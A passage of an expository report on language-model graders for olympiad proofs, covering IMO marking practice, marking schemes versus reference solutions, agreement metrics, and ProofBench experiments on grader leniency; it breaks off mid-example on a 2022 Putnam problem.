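# Rubrics, reference solutions and partial credit in machine grading of proofs

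## How proofs are marked and how a grader is tested

A mathematical proof is a written argument that a statement must be true, in which each step follows from earlier steps or from results the reader already accepts. Examiners in competitions and university courses mark proofs by reading them, which is slow and takes expertise. Researchers now also use language models to mark proofs, partly because language models now write so many of them. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to earn full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for school students. In this report, a grader is a language model that marks proofs, and a human marker is a person who does so.

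Many problems have no final answer to check, so a grader has to read the argument, which is far harder. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO): fix positive integers k and d, and prove that for every sufficiently large odd n, the digits of n^k in base 2n are all greater than d. Their other example, from the 2024 IMO, has an answer. It asks for all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a is the same for all large n. The only solution is a = b = 1, which a contestant could guess after trying a few small numbers. Nearly all the work is in proving that no other pair qualifies. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, warn that language models often reach correct answers in this way, through shortcuts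 or invented premises.

A computer can mechanically check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But students and contestants write in ordinary prose, and in 2025 Ma and colleagues still considered automatic translation into formal languages brittle. A person or a model therefore has to read the prose.

### Marking at the IMO

The IMO sets six problems over two days, and each contestant gets a whole number of points from 0 to 7 on each. Much of the research on graders uses this scale. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), the Jury, made up of the national team leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme for each problem before the contest, listing which steps earn or lose points. Coordinators from the host organisation then read each script, while the contestant's leader and deputy leader assess it independently. The two sides meet and try to agree on a mark. If they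 fail, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

A coordinator who blogs as vEnhance (2025) described the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. The coordinators first try the problem themselves. They then write the marking scheme without having seen any scripts, which vEnhance counts among the hardest parts of the job. The 2024 problem concerned a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, and the team was lucky enough to classify essentially every optimal strategy, so they knew in advance what a correct solution could look like. In 2025 the coordinators argued at length about a deduction that probably never came up, and had not prepared for a contestant whose final constant was too low because of one small, fixable slip.

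So even a marking scheme written by experts has gaps, and at the IMO people resolve them through discussion. According to the same coordinator's unofficial *Contest Rules FAQs*, leaders often work hard to figure out how a student's partial solution could be completed, especially when the approach is novel or uncommon. vEnhance also sometimes offered a higher mark than the leader had asked for, after deciphering a passage that matched an item in the scheme.

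In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a coordinator complained that AI company representatives had gone round the closing party of the 2025 contest with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate their models' proofs on the spot. Proper coordination relies on a confidential marking scheme, input from team leaders and discussion with other coordinators. A commenter who had once been an IMO team reserve replied that the difference between on-the-spot marking and proper coordination might matter a lot or not at all. A clean proof along the expected lines is quick to mark. If a proof is messy and non-standard, someone has to establish whether it is valid, and there has to be a standard deduction for a given gap.

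Equal differences in marks don't represent equal amounts of progress. vEnhance (2024), in *Against exploitable rubrics*, sets out the traditional meanings: 7 for a solved problem, 6 for a tiny slip, 5 for a small gap that isn't central to the argument, 2 for a lot of genuine progress, 1 for significant progress and 0 for busy work or special cases. The list omits 3 and 4 because markers first decide whether a script is a nearly complete solution, then adjust by a point or two. Points for separate parts don't necessarily add up either. On a two-part problem, either half alone might earn 2 points and both together 7. vEnhance notes, with some annoyance, that IMO schemes have been moving towards plain addition, which is usually more generous. A grader that estimated only what fraction of the proof was present would give half a proof 3 or 4 points, which is too many by the traditional convention.

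### What a grader gets to see

A grader always receives the problem and the proof to be marked. It usually also gets a general scale, meaning a description of each mark that is the same for every problem, such as "7 is complete and rigorous". What else it gets varies. Ma and colleagues built a data set called ProofBench, with 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems, and used it to compare four conditions:

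- nothing specific to the problem
- a reference solution, which is a correct proof for comparison
- a marking scheme
- both a reference solution and a marking scheme

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, use only the two extremes, which they call Blind and Full.

Ospanov and colleagues point out that a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme must solve the problem itself, then use its solution to judge the attempt. A reference solution removes the need to solve the problem, but doesn't specify how many marks each step is worth. A marking scheme does, though mostly for the approach its writer had in mind.

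People who design these tests try to prevent that last problem with instructions. The grader in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) receives a reference solution and the rule that a proof need not follow it. Human markers for ProofBench were told to treat the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist. Those for QEDBench, a set of university-level problems, were told to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its route. Whether a language model follows such instructions as well as a person does has to be tested.

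The most familiar complaint about graders is leniency, or giving higher marks than a human marker would. Giving the grader a reference solution, or a rubric showing what each step is worth, might curb it. It is less clear how these materials affect partial credit, a mark between zero and full for progress in an incomplete or flawed proof. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) argue in *RefGrader* that confirming a complete solution is conceptually simpler than assigning partial credit. To judge how far an unfinished attempt has got, a grader needs some idea of how that attempt could be finished, and knowing how to solve the problem by another method is not enough. Alternative proofs, which are correct but whose main steps differ from those of the reference solution, raise another difficulty. A reference solution helps a grader spot a missing step, but it could also lead the grader to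 take points off a proof that never needed that step.

### Comparing a grader with human markers

The usual test is to have people mark a set of proofs, have the grader mark the same set, and compare. Write $y_i$ for the human mark on proof $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the grader's mark, and $n$ for the number of proofs. The two most common measures are

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i), \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

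Bias keeps the sign of each difference, so a lenient grader has a bias above zero and a harsh one a bias below zero. Mean absolute error (MAE) drops the sign and gives the average distance in points. Within-one agreement is the share of proofs on which the two marks differ by at most one point. Here is an invented example with five proofs:

| | Proof A | Proof B | Proof C | Proof D | Proof E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
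| Human mark | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Grader mark | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Difference | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The differences sum to +2, so the bias is +0.4, which means the grader is slightly generous on average. The MAE is 1.2, and only two of the five marks are within one point. This grader gives 2 points to a worthless proof and takes 2 from a perfect one, and those errors mostly cancel in the average. If it had given proof D a 5 as well, the bias would have been zero and the MAE would have risen to 1.6. A bias near zero is therefore weak evidence of accurate marking unless the MAE is also small.

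Within-one agreement can overstate how well a grader works, because contest marks bunch together. Mahdavi and colleagues took human-marked solutions from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent competitions, and removed most of the solutions marked zero to balance the set. Even then, always predicting the most common mark would have been within one point of the human mark 56% of the time.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) tries to correct for this sort of luck. It is

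$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{actual}}}{D_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $D_{\text{actual}}$ is the average squared difference between the human mark and the grader's mark for the same proof, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared difference over all pairings of a human mark with a grader mark, whichever proofs they belong to. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Because QWK squares the differences, one error of four points costs as much as sixteen errors of one point.

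In the example, $D_{\text{actual}}$ is 12/5 = 2.4. Pairing every human mark with every grader mark gives 25 pairs, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is 300/25 = 12. The QWK is then 1 − 2.4/12 = 0.80. This score is high even though the grader missed by two points on three of the five proofs, because the wide spread of the human marks makes $D_{\text{chance}}$ large.

Conversely, QWK can be low despite close agreement when nearly all the marks are the same, a weakness that Mahdavi and colleagues also describe. Suppose a human marker gives nine proofs a 0 and one proof a 2, and the grader does the same but gives the 2 to a different proof. They agree exactly on eight of the ten proofs, but the QWK is −0.11. This makes it risky to compare QWK across data sets with different spreads of marks, and Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that no single measure is reliable enough alone.

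For some purposes, it only matters whether a proof is good enough. Pass/fail agreement is the share of proofs that the grader and the human marker put on the same side of a threshold, usually 6 points out of 7. In the five-proof example, it is 4 in 5 because the grader fails proof E and the human marker passes it. With a threshold of 5, they would agree on all five proofs.

Agreement in real data can be just as sensitive to the pass mark. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* includes an audit of 50 proofs, sampled so that each of the grader's marks was about equally common. With a pass mark of 5, the grader and the human auditors agreed on pass or fail for 48 proofs. They gave the same mark on only 30, and the grader was harsher on the other 20. In many of those 20, the grader gave a 5 and the auditors gave a 6 or 7, so raising the pass mark to 6 would reduce pass/fail agreement to 39 proofs.

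### How far trained people agree

All of these measures use human marks as the standard, but human markers disagree with each other. For ProofBench, Ma and colleagues employed five experts with experience at the level of national olympiads or the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. After a calibration phase, the experts marked proofs using a shared marking scheme. For 41% of the proofs, more than one expert gave a mark, and these marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, about one in eight, the marks differed by at least two points. The experts settled these cases by discussion, which should make the final marks more consistent than those of any one marker.

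Ospanov and colleagues report similar figures for Trojan-Bench(H), a set of 48 solutions to USAMO problems into which people had planted errors. Two annotators had a QWK of 0.76 and an MAE of 0.62. Their marks were within one point on 85% of the solutions and identical on 58%. The invented grader above has a higher QWK, 0.80, but only about half the within-one agreement, which is a good reason to read the two numbers together. In a separate audit of 50 machine-made flawed proofs, the experts were never more than one point apart, but they gave identical marks only 51% of the time.

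A grader therefore can't be expected to match a human marker exactly on this scale. If its marks typically differ from a human marker's by about half a point, it is doing about as well as a second human marker would. Errors of two points or more are less excusable, since human markers make them on only a minority of proofs. Markers agree more easily on coarser marks. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% when markers simply call competition proofs correct or incorrect.

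Mahdavi and colleagues had people mark 90 model-written solutions to problems from the IMO shortlist using four grades (incorrect, some correct information, almost correct, correct). They chose these over the eight whole marks from 0 to 7 because they expected human markers to be less consistent with eight, and because marking that finely takes much more effort. To compare the four grades with a grader's marks out of 7, they converted them to 1, 3, 5 and 7. As a result, a grader that correctly gives a worthless proof 0 is counted as one point too harsh.

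## What marking schemes and grading instructions say

IMO coordinators write a marking scheme for people who will argue about it afterwards. A machine grader can't do that, and it gets its standard only from the prompt researchers write, which contains some general instructions, usually a scale, and sometimes a marking scheme for the problem. Differences in this text can change an unfinished proof's score by several points, even between two graders that are equally good at the mathematics.

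### The three parts of a marking scheme

For ProofBench, Ma and colleagues borrowed their format from Evan Chen, the IMO coordinator known online as vEnhance. Chen has written guidance for the problem captains of another contest, the United States Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO). A scheme in this format has three parts:

- checkpoints, which are steps that carry a stated number of points
- zero-credit items, which look like progress but earn nothing, such as restating the problem or conjecturing a fact without proving it
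- deductions for typical flaws, which either subtract a point or two or impose a cap, meaning a limit on the total mark whatever the checkpoints add up to

Ma and colleagues had a language model write the marking schemes according to their rules. At least 4 of the 7 points must go to the main idea and the critical steps, and at most 3 to routine work. If two checkpoints fill the same logical gap, only the larger counts. A proof loses no points for slips in notation or arithmetic unless they break the argument. If several deductions apply, only the largest takes effect.

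### A scheme worked through

One published scheme is for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO. The problem concerns a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some $k$ smaller than $n$, every real polynomial of degree $k$ that divides $P$ has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that $P$ has a nonreal root.

The reference solution is a proof by contradiction. Suppose all the roots are real.

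1. Keep only $k+1$ of the roots and discard the rest, so that $n = k+1$.
2. Leave out one root at a time. This gives $n$ polynomials of degree $n-1$, each with a zero coefficient somewhere. The zero can't be the first or last coefficient, which leaves only $n-2$ places for it. By the pigeonhole principle, two of the polynomials have a zero in the same place.
3. Write these two polynomials as $(x+r_1)Q$ and $(x+r_2)Q$, where $Q$ is the product of the factors they share. If $b_m$ is the coefficient of $x^m$ in $Q$, the shared zero means that $r_1b_m + b_{m-1} = 0$ and $r_2b_m + b_{m-1} = 0$. Since $r_1$ and $r_2$ are different, $b_m$ and $b_{m-1}$ must both be zero.
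4. So $Q$ has two zero coefficients in a row. The final lemma is that this can't happen to a polynomial whose roots are all real and distinct. Differentiating it enough times would produce a double root at 0, whereas every derivative of such a polynomial has distinct roots.

The checkpoints follow these steps:

| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce to $n = k+1$ and set up the argument, or prove the case $k = 1$ | 1 |
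| Pigeonhole step | 2 |
| Deduce two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove the final lemma | 2 (1 for a partial proof) |

The score is capped at 6 if the proof doesn't justify the reduction, at 5 if the lemma is flawed, and at 3 if the proof stops after the pigeonhole step. A proof loses 1 point for a minor gap, such as never using the fact that $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ. It gets no points for working through specific examples, merely stating a theorem, or merely remarking that none of the roots is zero.

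A proof that stops after the pigeonhole step gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, and the cap of 3 makes no difference. A proof with every step in place but a flawed final lemma gets 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, which the cap reduces to 5. If that proof also doesn't use the fact that $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ, it still gets 5, because only one deduction can apply, and subtracting a point from 6 gives the same result as capping at 5.

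Other cases are less clear. Suppose a contestant does the pigeonhole step, can't see how to use it, and separately proves the lemma. The checkpoints add up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, but if the proof is judged to "stop after" the pigeonhole step, it gets 3. Two sensible markers could disagree about that, and at an olympiad they would discuss it, but a machine grader has to pick one reading.

The first point is also rather easy to earn. The case $k = 1$ takes one line, since a real root $r$ would give the factor $x - r$, whose coefficients 1 and $-r$ are both nonzero. That line earns as much credit as the reduction in the full proof.

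### What half a proof is worth

Three points for stopping at the pigeonhole step is generous by the traditional meanings of scores that Chen describes, in which even a lot of genuine progress earns only 2. Ma and colleagues adopted Chen's three headings but not Chen's way of adding up points.

The difference is clear in a human-written scheme that they tried showing to the scheme-writing model as an example. The problem asks whether infinitely many whole numbers contain the digits 2, 0, 2, 3 in a row in every base from 4 to 10,000. Showing that one such number would lead to infinitely many earns 1 point. A serious attempt at induction that mishandles the main difficulty also earns 1, and a further idea about keeping the bases compatible raises the mark to 2. These points don't add, so a contestant who never gets past the main difficulty can't score more than 2. A contestant who solves the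 problem but completely omits the base case of the induction loses only 1 point out of 7. There is hardly any way to score 3 or 4.

The additive style came from the researchers' instructions, which require the checkpoints to sum to 7. The experts who reviewed the schemes commented that adding points up to 7 didn't fit well with the contest schemes available to them.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, went the other way. They built IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems (not to be confused with ProofBench), and a grader for it based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader sees a reference solution and grading guidelines for the problem, but it can only choose among four marks:

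- 7 for a complete and rigorous solution, even if discarded attempts come before it
- 6 for a sound core argument with minor errors or small gaps
- 1 for substantial progress that the problem's guidelines explicitly mention
- 0 for everything else

A solution that leaves out the proof of a major component can't get a score of 6. Partial results generally can't get a score of 1 if the guidelines don't mention them.

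This is closer to how olympiad marks are distributed, since Luong and colleagues note that the great majority of olympiad solutions get either 5 to 7 points or 0 to 2. But it fits the exceptions poorly, and their human markers could give any whole mark from 0 to 7. In a companion set of 1,000 human-marked proofs, they sort human marks of 1 to 3 into the category worth 1, and marks of 4 to 6 into the category worth 6. Even a grader that always picked the right category would be off by an average of 3.9% of full marks, or about 0.27 points, but for any proof that a person marked 3 or 4, the error would be 2 points.

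ProofBench has a general scale too, which Ma and colleagues give to the grader when it has no marking scheme. On this scale, 3 or 4 is for proofs that capture some key ideas but have significant errors or missing steps, and 5 or 6 is for proofs that are valid overall with only minor issues. Here is how the two unfinished USAMO proofs would fare under each document, on the most natural reading:

| | Stops after the pigeonhole step | Complete except for a flawed lemma |
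|---|---|---|
| ProofBench marking scheme | 3 | 5 |
| ProofBench general scale | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 (5 or 6 if the flaw is minor) |
| IMO-ProofBench scale | 1 if the guidelines name this step, otherwise 0 | 6 if the flaw is minor, otherwise 1 or 0 |

The two proofs score 2 points apart under the marking scheme but may get the same score on the general scale. That scale has only four possible scores, so the second proof's score can change by 5 points or more depending on whether the grader thinks the flaw is minor, a kind of question human markers argue about.

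The ProofBench general scale is also lenient. A grader that follows its wording will give 3 or 4 to proofs that an olympiad marker would give 1 or 2. If a grader without a marking scheme scores weak proofs too high, some of the excess may come from following the scale.

Prompts that ask only for a pass or fail have a simpler version of the same problem, because someone must decide how good a proof has to be to pass. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) compared several such prompts in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. (The group is mostly at NVIDIA, and its first author is not the Mahdavi behind *RefGrader*.) Under one prompt, from the Open Proof Corpus data set, the grader should pass any solution that would earn at least 5 out of 7, and forgivable faults include easily fixed miscalculations and missed edge cases. Another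 prompt allows a pass only if every step has a rigorous justification. Of the ProofBench proofs that human markers had given 6 or 7, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B passed 79% with the first prompt and 26% with the second.

### How models write the schemes, and how experts rate them

Contests rarely publish their marking schemes, so researchers who want one for every problem must write the schemes themselves or have a model do it. Ma and colleagues gave a model the problem and its reference solutions, told it to treat the official solution as correct, and asked it for the three parts.

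They chose the model and the prompt in two trials, in which two experts rated each scheme from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the scheme was as good as an expert's, a 2 that it was mostly correct but could use better details, and a 1 that it seemed reasonable but didn't define the point allocations well. In the first trial, on 18 problems, the experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to OpenAI's o3. In the second, on 36 problems, they slightly preferred the schemes that Gemini wrote without seeing human examples. One expert rated these higher in 13 cases and lower in 10, the other rated them higher in 17 and lower in 8, and the rest were ties. Both experts gave a 2 or 3 to 35 of the 36 schemes.

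That is encouraging, but a scheme rated 2 can still miss corner cases, where a grader most needs help. The figure was lower for the final data set, where the experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. If that share holds across all 145 problems, about 20 have a scheme that falls short of that standard.

The experts' most serious complaint was that many schemes gave partial credit for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula, with no proof and no indication of why it mattered. This is a bad flaw in a scheme for grading language models, because they are very good at stating relevant lemmas. The experts also kept finding deductions for minor calculation errors, though the prompt had explicitly forbidden such deductions, and points tended to follow the steps of the official solution. Ma and colleagues revised the prompt in response, and the USAMO scheme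 above gives no points for "merely stating theorems".

These schemes also shaped the human marks. ProofBench's experts had the model-written scheme when they marked each proof, and could also consult an AI-written assessment of it. They could depart from both, but a grader's agreement with them is still agreement with people who had read the same scheme.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper by the team behind MathArena, gives a less favorable account of the same method. The team had a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, draft schemes for the six problems of the 2026 USAMO from several reference solutions. Several drafts weren't good enough, some because they were so rigid that they excluded minor variations of valid approaches, and the team made significant changes to most of the drafts by hand. Even then, small issues of phrasing often misled the graders and were a major source of disagreement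 between the graders' marks and the team's.

Six problems isn't many, and the MathArena team may have had higher standards. But ProofBench's experts rated schemes by reading them, while the MathArena team discovered the phrasing problems only after graders had used the schemes on real proofs. An expert reading "stops after the pigeonhole step" knows what the writer meant and moves on, so I expect ratings from reading alone to miss many such faults.

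### Binding or advisory

A grader also needs to know how much authority the scheme has. In ProofBench's main prompt, which supplies both a reference solution and a scheme, the scheme is "advisory guidance, not a script". The grader's priorities are, in order, the validity of the mathematics, any constraints in the problem, the scheme, and the reference solution. Ma and colleagues also wrote a strict version, in which the grader "must follow this scheme when assigning points". They describe this version as penalising any deviation from the scheme, but the prompt they print under that name contains no such instruction and includes a note that other solutions may be valid. The strict version still lowered the average mark from all three graders they tried it on.

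The choice between the strict and advisory prompts matters most when the scheme is faulty. Suppose a scheme has a checkpoint worth 1 point for stating a lemma. Under the strict prompt, a proof that states the lemma but never uses it earns the point. Under the advisory prompt, the grader should refuse the point, because a separate instruction limits credit to claims that the proof adequately justifies. But a grader allowed to overrule bad checkpoints can also overrule good ones, and a cap is not much use if the grader can find a reason not to apply it.

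IMO-ProofBench treats its problem-specific guidelines as largely binding. They take precedence over the general scale, especially for partial credit, so a grader should normally give 0 for a partial result outside the guidelines, even an impressive one. The MathArena team addressed rigidity by rewriting the marking schemes themselves to allow for more variation.

The NVIDIA group's prompt for marking out of 7 with a reference solution and scheme reuses ProofBench's wording almost verbatim, so it isn't independent support for the advisory approach. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues also use "rubric" to mean different things for different data sets. For ProofBench and MathArena proofs, it is the scheme that came with the data. For the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-OSS-120B wrote one from the reference proof where needed. For problems with a final answer, it is just the expected answer, which makes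 grading a much easier matching task.

The wording also complicates ProofBench's comparison of graders with and without each document. The grader that gets both a reference solution and a scheme has the advisory prompt, while the grader that gets only the scheme is told to follow it exactly. Graders without a scheme get the general scale instead. A change in marks between these conditions could therefore come from the missing document, the different instructions, or both.

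## Experiments that take away the marking scheme or the reference

The most direct way to find out how a marking scheme or reference solution affects a grader is to have the grader mark the same proofs with and without it. Ma and colleagues ran the fullest experiment of this kind, on ProofBench. Its 145 problems come from six contests held between 2022 and 2025: the IMO, the USAMO, the Putnam, the Asia Pacific and European Girls' olympiads, and the tests that select the US team for the IMO. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem. Most of the 435 proofs are poor. Experts gave them an average of about 2.4 out of 7, and even the strongest of the three models earned 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems.

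### Eight graders in four conditions

Six models marked every proof in all four conditions. Ma and colleagues tried two more open-weight graders, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each cell below gives the bias, then the MAE.

| Grader | Nothing | Reference | Scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 / 1.68 | +0.48 / 1.33 | −0.38 / 1.07 | −0.01 / 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 / 1.71 | +0.80 / 1.40 | −0.18 / 1.02 | +0.30 / 1.06 |
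| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 / 2.11 | +1.29 / 1.91 | +0.15 / 1.14 | +0.63 / 1.34 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 / 1.91 | +0.95 / 1.50 | +0.31 / 1.23 | +0.76 / 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 / 2.84 | +2.45 / 2.74 | +0.42 / 1.30 | +0.73 / 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 / 3.00 | +1.89 / 2.37 | +1.00 / 1.83 | +1.82 / 2.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | +2.36 / 2.63 | +1.43 / 1.86 | +0.04 / 1.35 | +0.72 / 1.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +3.90 / 3.95 | +3.10 / 3.19 | +3.15 / 3.19 | +3.16 / 3.21 |

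Without the marking scheme or the reference solution, o3 marks almost a point too high on average. Adding the reference alone halves that bias. Adding the scheme alone makes o3 mark slightly too low, but it reduces the MAE much more than the reference does. With both documents, the bias nearly disappears, and 76.5% of o3's marks fall within one point of the human mark, up from 49.5% with neither. This is still below the experts' 87.5% agreement with each other.

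o3's bias of −0.01 is near zero because larger errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. With both documents, it marked its own proofs 0.37 points too low on average and Gemini's 0.31 too high. Gemini's remaining leniency is mainly towards its own proofs. Even with both documents, it marked them 1.42 points too high, compared with 0.45 too high for DeepSeek-R1's and 0.09 too low for o3's.

For each of the six main graders, the marking scheme reduces error more than the reference solution does. The difference is largest for DeepSeek-R1, whose error barely changes with the reference but falls by more than half with the scheme. Among the extra graders, only Llama breaks this pattern, since either document helps it by the same amount. Its marks would still be far too high with both documents, averaging about 5.6 out of 7, compared with about 6.3 with neither and an expert average of 2.4.

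Some of the marking scheme's advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the experts marked with the same schemes. A grader with only the reference solution has to guess how many points the experts would give each step. The size of this effect is hard to determine, though when Ma and colleagues replaced the schemes with newly written ones, o3's error rose but stayed below its level with the reference alone.

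The scheme also replaces the lenient general scale, so moving from "nothing" to "scheme" changes two things at once. The table's first two columns give the cleanest comparison, because the scale stays the same and the reference is the only important addition. Adding the reference lowers every grader's MAE, by between 0.11 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 0.77 points (Qwen3-235B), so a reference does help a grader that has no scheme.

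### Adding a reference to a scheme

The last two columns are puzzling because a reference on its own lowers every grader's marks, but adding one to a marking scheme raises them for all eight graders. Llama's marks rise by less than 0.01. Adding a reference to the scheme also increases the error for every grader except o3.

GPT-5's increase of 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1's of 0.06 could easily be noise. When Ma and colleagues repeated the o3 test with both documents five times, the MAE had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Gemini's increase of 0.20 and GPT-4o's of 0.37 are harder to dismiss as noise.

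It would be easy to invent a reason why a reference makes graders generous. Perhaps a grader that knows how the proof should end mentally fills in the missing steps. But the instructions change too, from strict wording with the scheme alone to the advisory prompt with both documents. Ma and colleagues also ran three of the graders with both documents and strict wording, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

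| Grader | Scheme only, strict | Both, strict | Both, advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.38 / 1.07 | −0.30 / 1.10 | −0.01 / 0.96 |
| o4-mini | +0.31 / 1.23 | +0.40 / 1.27 | +0.76 / 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.15 / 1.14 | +0.32 / 1.23 | +0.63 / 1.34 |

Adding the reference while keeping the wording roughly the same (first column to second) raises the marks by only 0.08 to 0.17 points. Changing the wording (second column to third) raises them by another 0.30 to 0.37. So between two-thirds and four-fifths of the apparent effect of the reference comes from the instructions.

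o3, the one grader that seemed to benefit from having both the marking scheme and the reference, improves only with the advisory prompt. Under strict wording, adding the reference makes it very slightly worse. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strong grader can use a scheme flexibly, while a weaker one awards undeserved points when given that freedom. They didn't test the remaining combination, a scheme alone with advisory wording, which would show whether o3 needs the reference.

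In a later experiment, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) kept the style of prompt fixed. For *QED-Nano*, they trained a small model to write olympiad proofs, using a grader's marks as the reward. To choose the grader, they had two Qwen models write proofs for 60 problems from the training set. They then compared three setups of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, testing each with a marking scheme alone and with a marking scheme plus a reference solution.

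Their unusual measure of error subtracts a grader's average mark on each problem from its mark for each proof, then compares the results with those of a yardstick grader, calculated the same way. If the yardstick gives three proofs of a problem 1, 3 and 5, and the candidate gives them 2, 4 and 6, both are left with −2, 0 and +2. The error is therefore zero, even though the candidate marks every proof one point too high. This suits their purpose because the training method only compares proofs of the same problem.

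| Grader | Scheme | Scheme and reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning | 1.16 | 1.24 |

The reference made all three slightly worse, and Qu and colleagues left it out of the final grader. The differences are under a tenth of a point, and they were measured against marks from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which Qu and colleagues had found consistent with human judgment. Gemini 3 Pro had also written the marking schemes, so a grader that follows the scheme closely may agree with Gemini 3 Pro more often than it would with a human marker. If so, anything that distracts the grader from the scheme would make it appear less accurate.

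On a separate set of human-marked proofs from MathArena, the prompt's wording again mattered more than the reference. Switching from ProofBench's advisory prompt to a strict one cut GPT-OSS-20B's error from 1.43 to 1.21.

The two experiments give little reason to add a reference solution when the grader already has a detailed marking scheme and strict instructions to follow it, but they also don't show that adding one does much harm.

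### Weak proofs and strong proofs

The documents lowered o3's marks for bad proofs and raised its marks for good ones. Without the documents, o3 marked proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points too high by 1.7 points on average. On proofs that deserved 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points more with the documents than without them. Subtracting a point from every mark would not have had the same benefit, because it would have lowered the marks for good proofs too.

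The graders also ranked proofs better when they had both the marking scheme and the reference solution than when they had neither. Ma and colleagues compared each grader's ranking of the three proofs of each problem with the human ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Tau rose for all six main graders, from 0.44 to 0.50 for o3 and from 0.10 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1. Subtracting a constant from every mark can't change the order of the marks, so the graders must have been telling the proofs apart better.

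Ma and colleagues take the asymmetry as support for their hypothesis that a grader without documents struggles to judge how far a proof has got. The asymmetry fits this hypothesis, but any grader that became less accurate would show some of it. A proof worth 0 can only be marked too high and a proof worth 7 can only be marked too low, so random errors would look like leniency towards weak proofs and harshness towards strong ones. The lenient general scale also raises the marks of weak proofs.

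In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi and colleagues found a related pattern when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro no documents and a different general scale. It overmarked proofs worth 0 to 4 and did much better on those worth 5 or more. Its MAE on the MathArena proofs was 2.32, worse than the 1.87 that would have come from giving every proof the average human mark. On their IMO shortlist proofs the gap was smaller, with an MAE of 1.76 for Gemini and 1.68 for the average mark.

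The effect of the documents is even larger when nearly all the proofs are bad. Ma and colleagues had two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, attempt 36 of the problems, and about 70% of the resulting proofs earned 0. The MAEs were:

| Grader | Nothing | Both |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.76 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.65 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 2.46 |

DeepSeek-R1 improves greatly with the documents, but a grader that gave every proof 0 would do almost as well. The experts' marks averaged about 0.85, so that grader's MAE would also be about 0.85. All three models have a higher MAE than this without the documents. With them, DeepSeek-R1's is only slightly lower, and GPT-4o's is still much higher.

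### Could the grader have solved the problem?

A grader that can't solve a problem should benefit most from seeing a solution, because it has none of its own to compare a proof with. To test this, Ma and colleagues split the problems by the score o3's own proof had earned. Where that score was 2 or less, o3 without the documents marked too high by an average of 1.4 points. Where it was 5 or more, o3 gave 0.9 points more with the documents than without. They conclude that difficulty in solving a problem directly impairs a grader's ability to judge partial progress on it.

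These numbers are close to the 1.7 and 0.8 from the split between weak and strong proofs, and the two splits overlap heavily. If o3 failed a problem, its proof is weak by definition, and the problem was probably hard for the other two models too. The leniency could come from the grader's inability to solve the problem or from the weakness of the proofs. To separate these explanations, o3 would need to mark, with and without the documents, weak proofs of problems it can solve.

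Problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam gives one example of what the documents can change. It concerns sums $a_1X_1 + \dots + a_nX_n$, where the $a_i$ are integers and each $X_i$ is independently 1 with probability $p$, −1 with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find every $p$ for which no value of the sum is ever more likely than 0. o3's proof relied on log-concavity, the inequality that the square of each probability is at least the product of the probabilities on either side of it.

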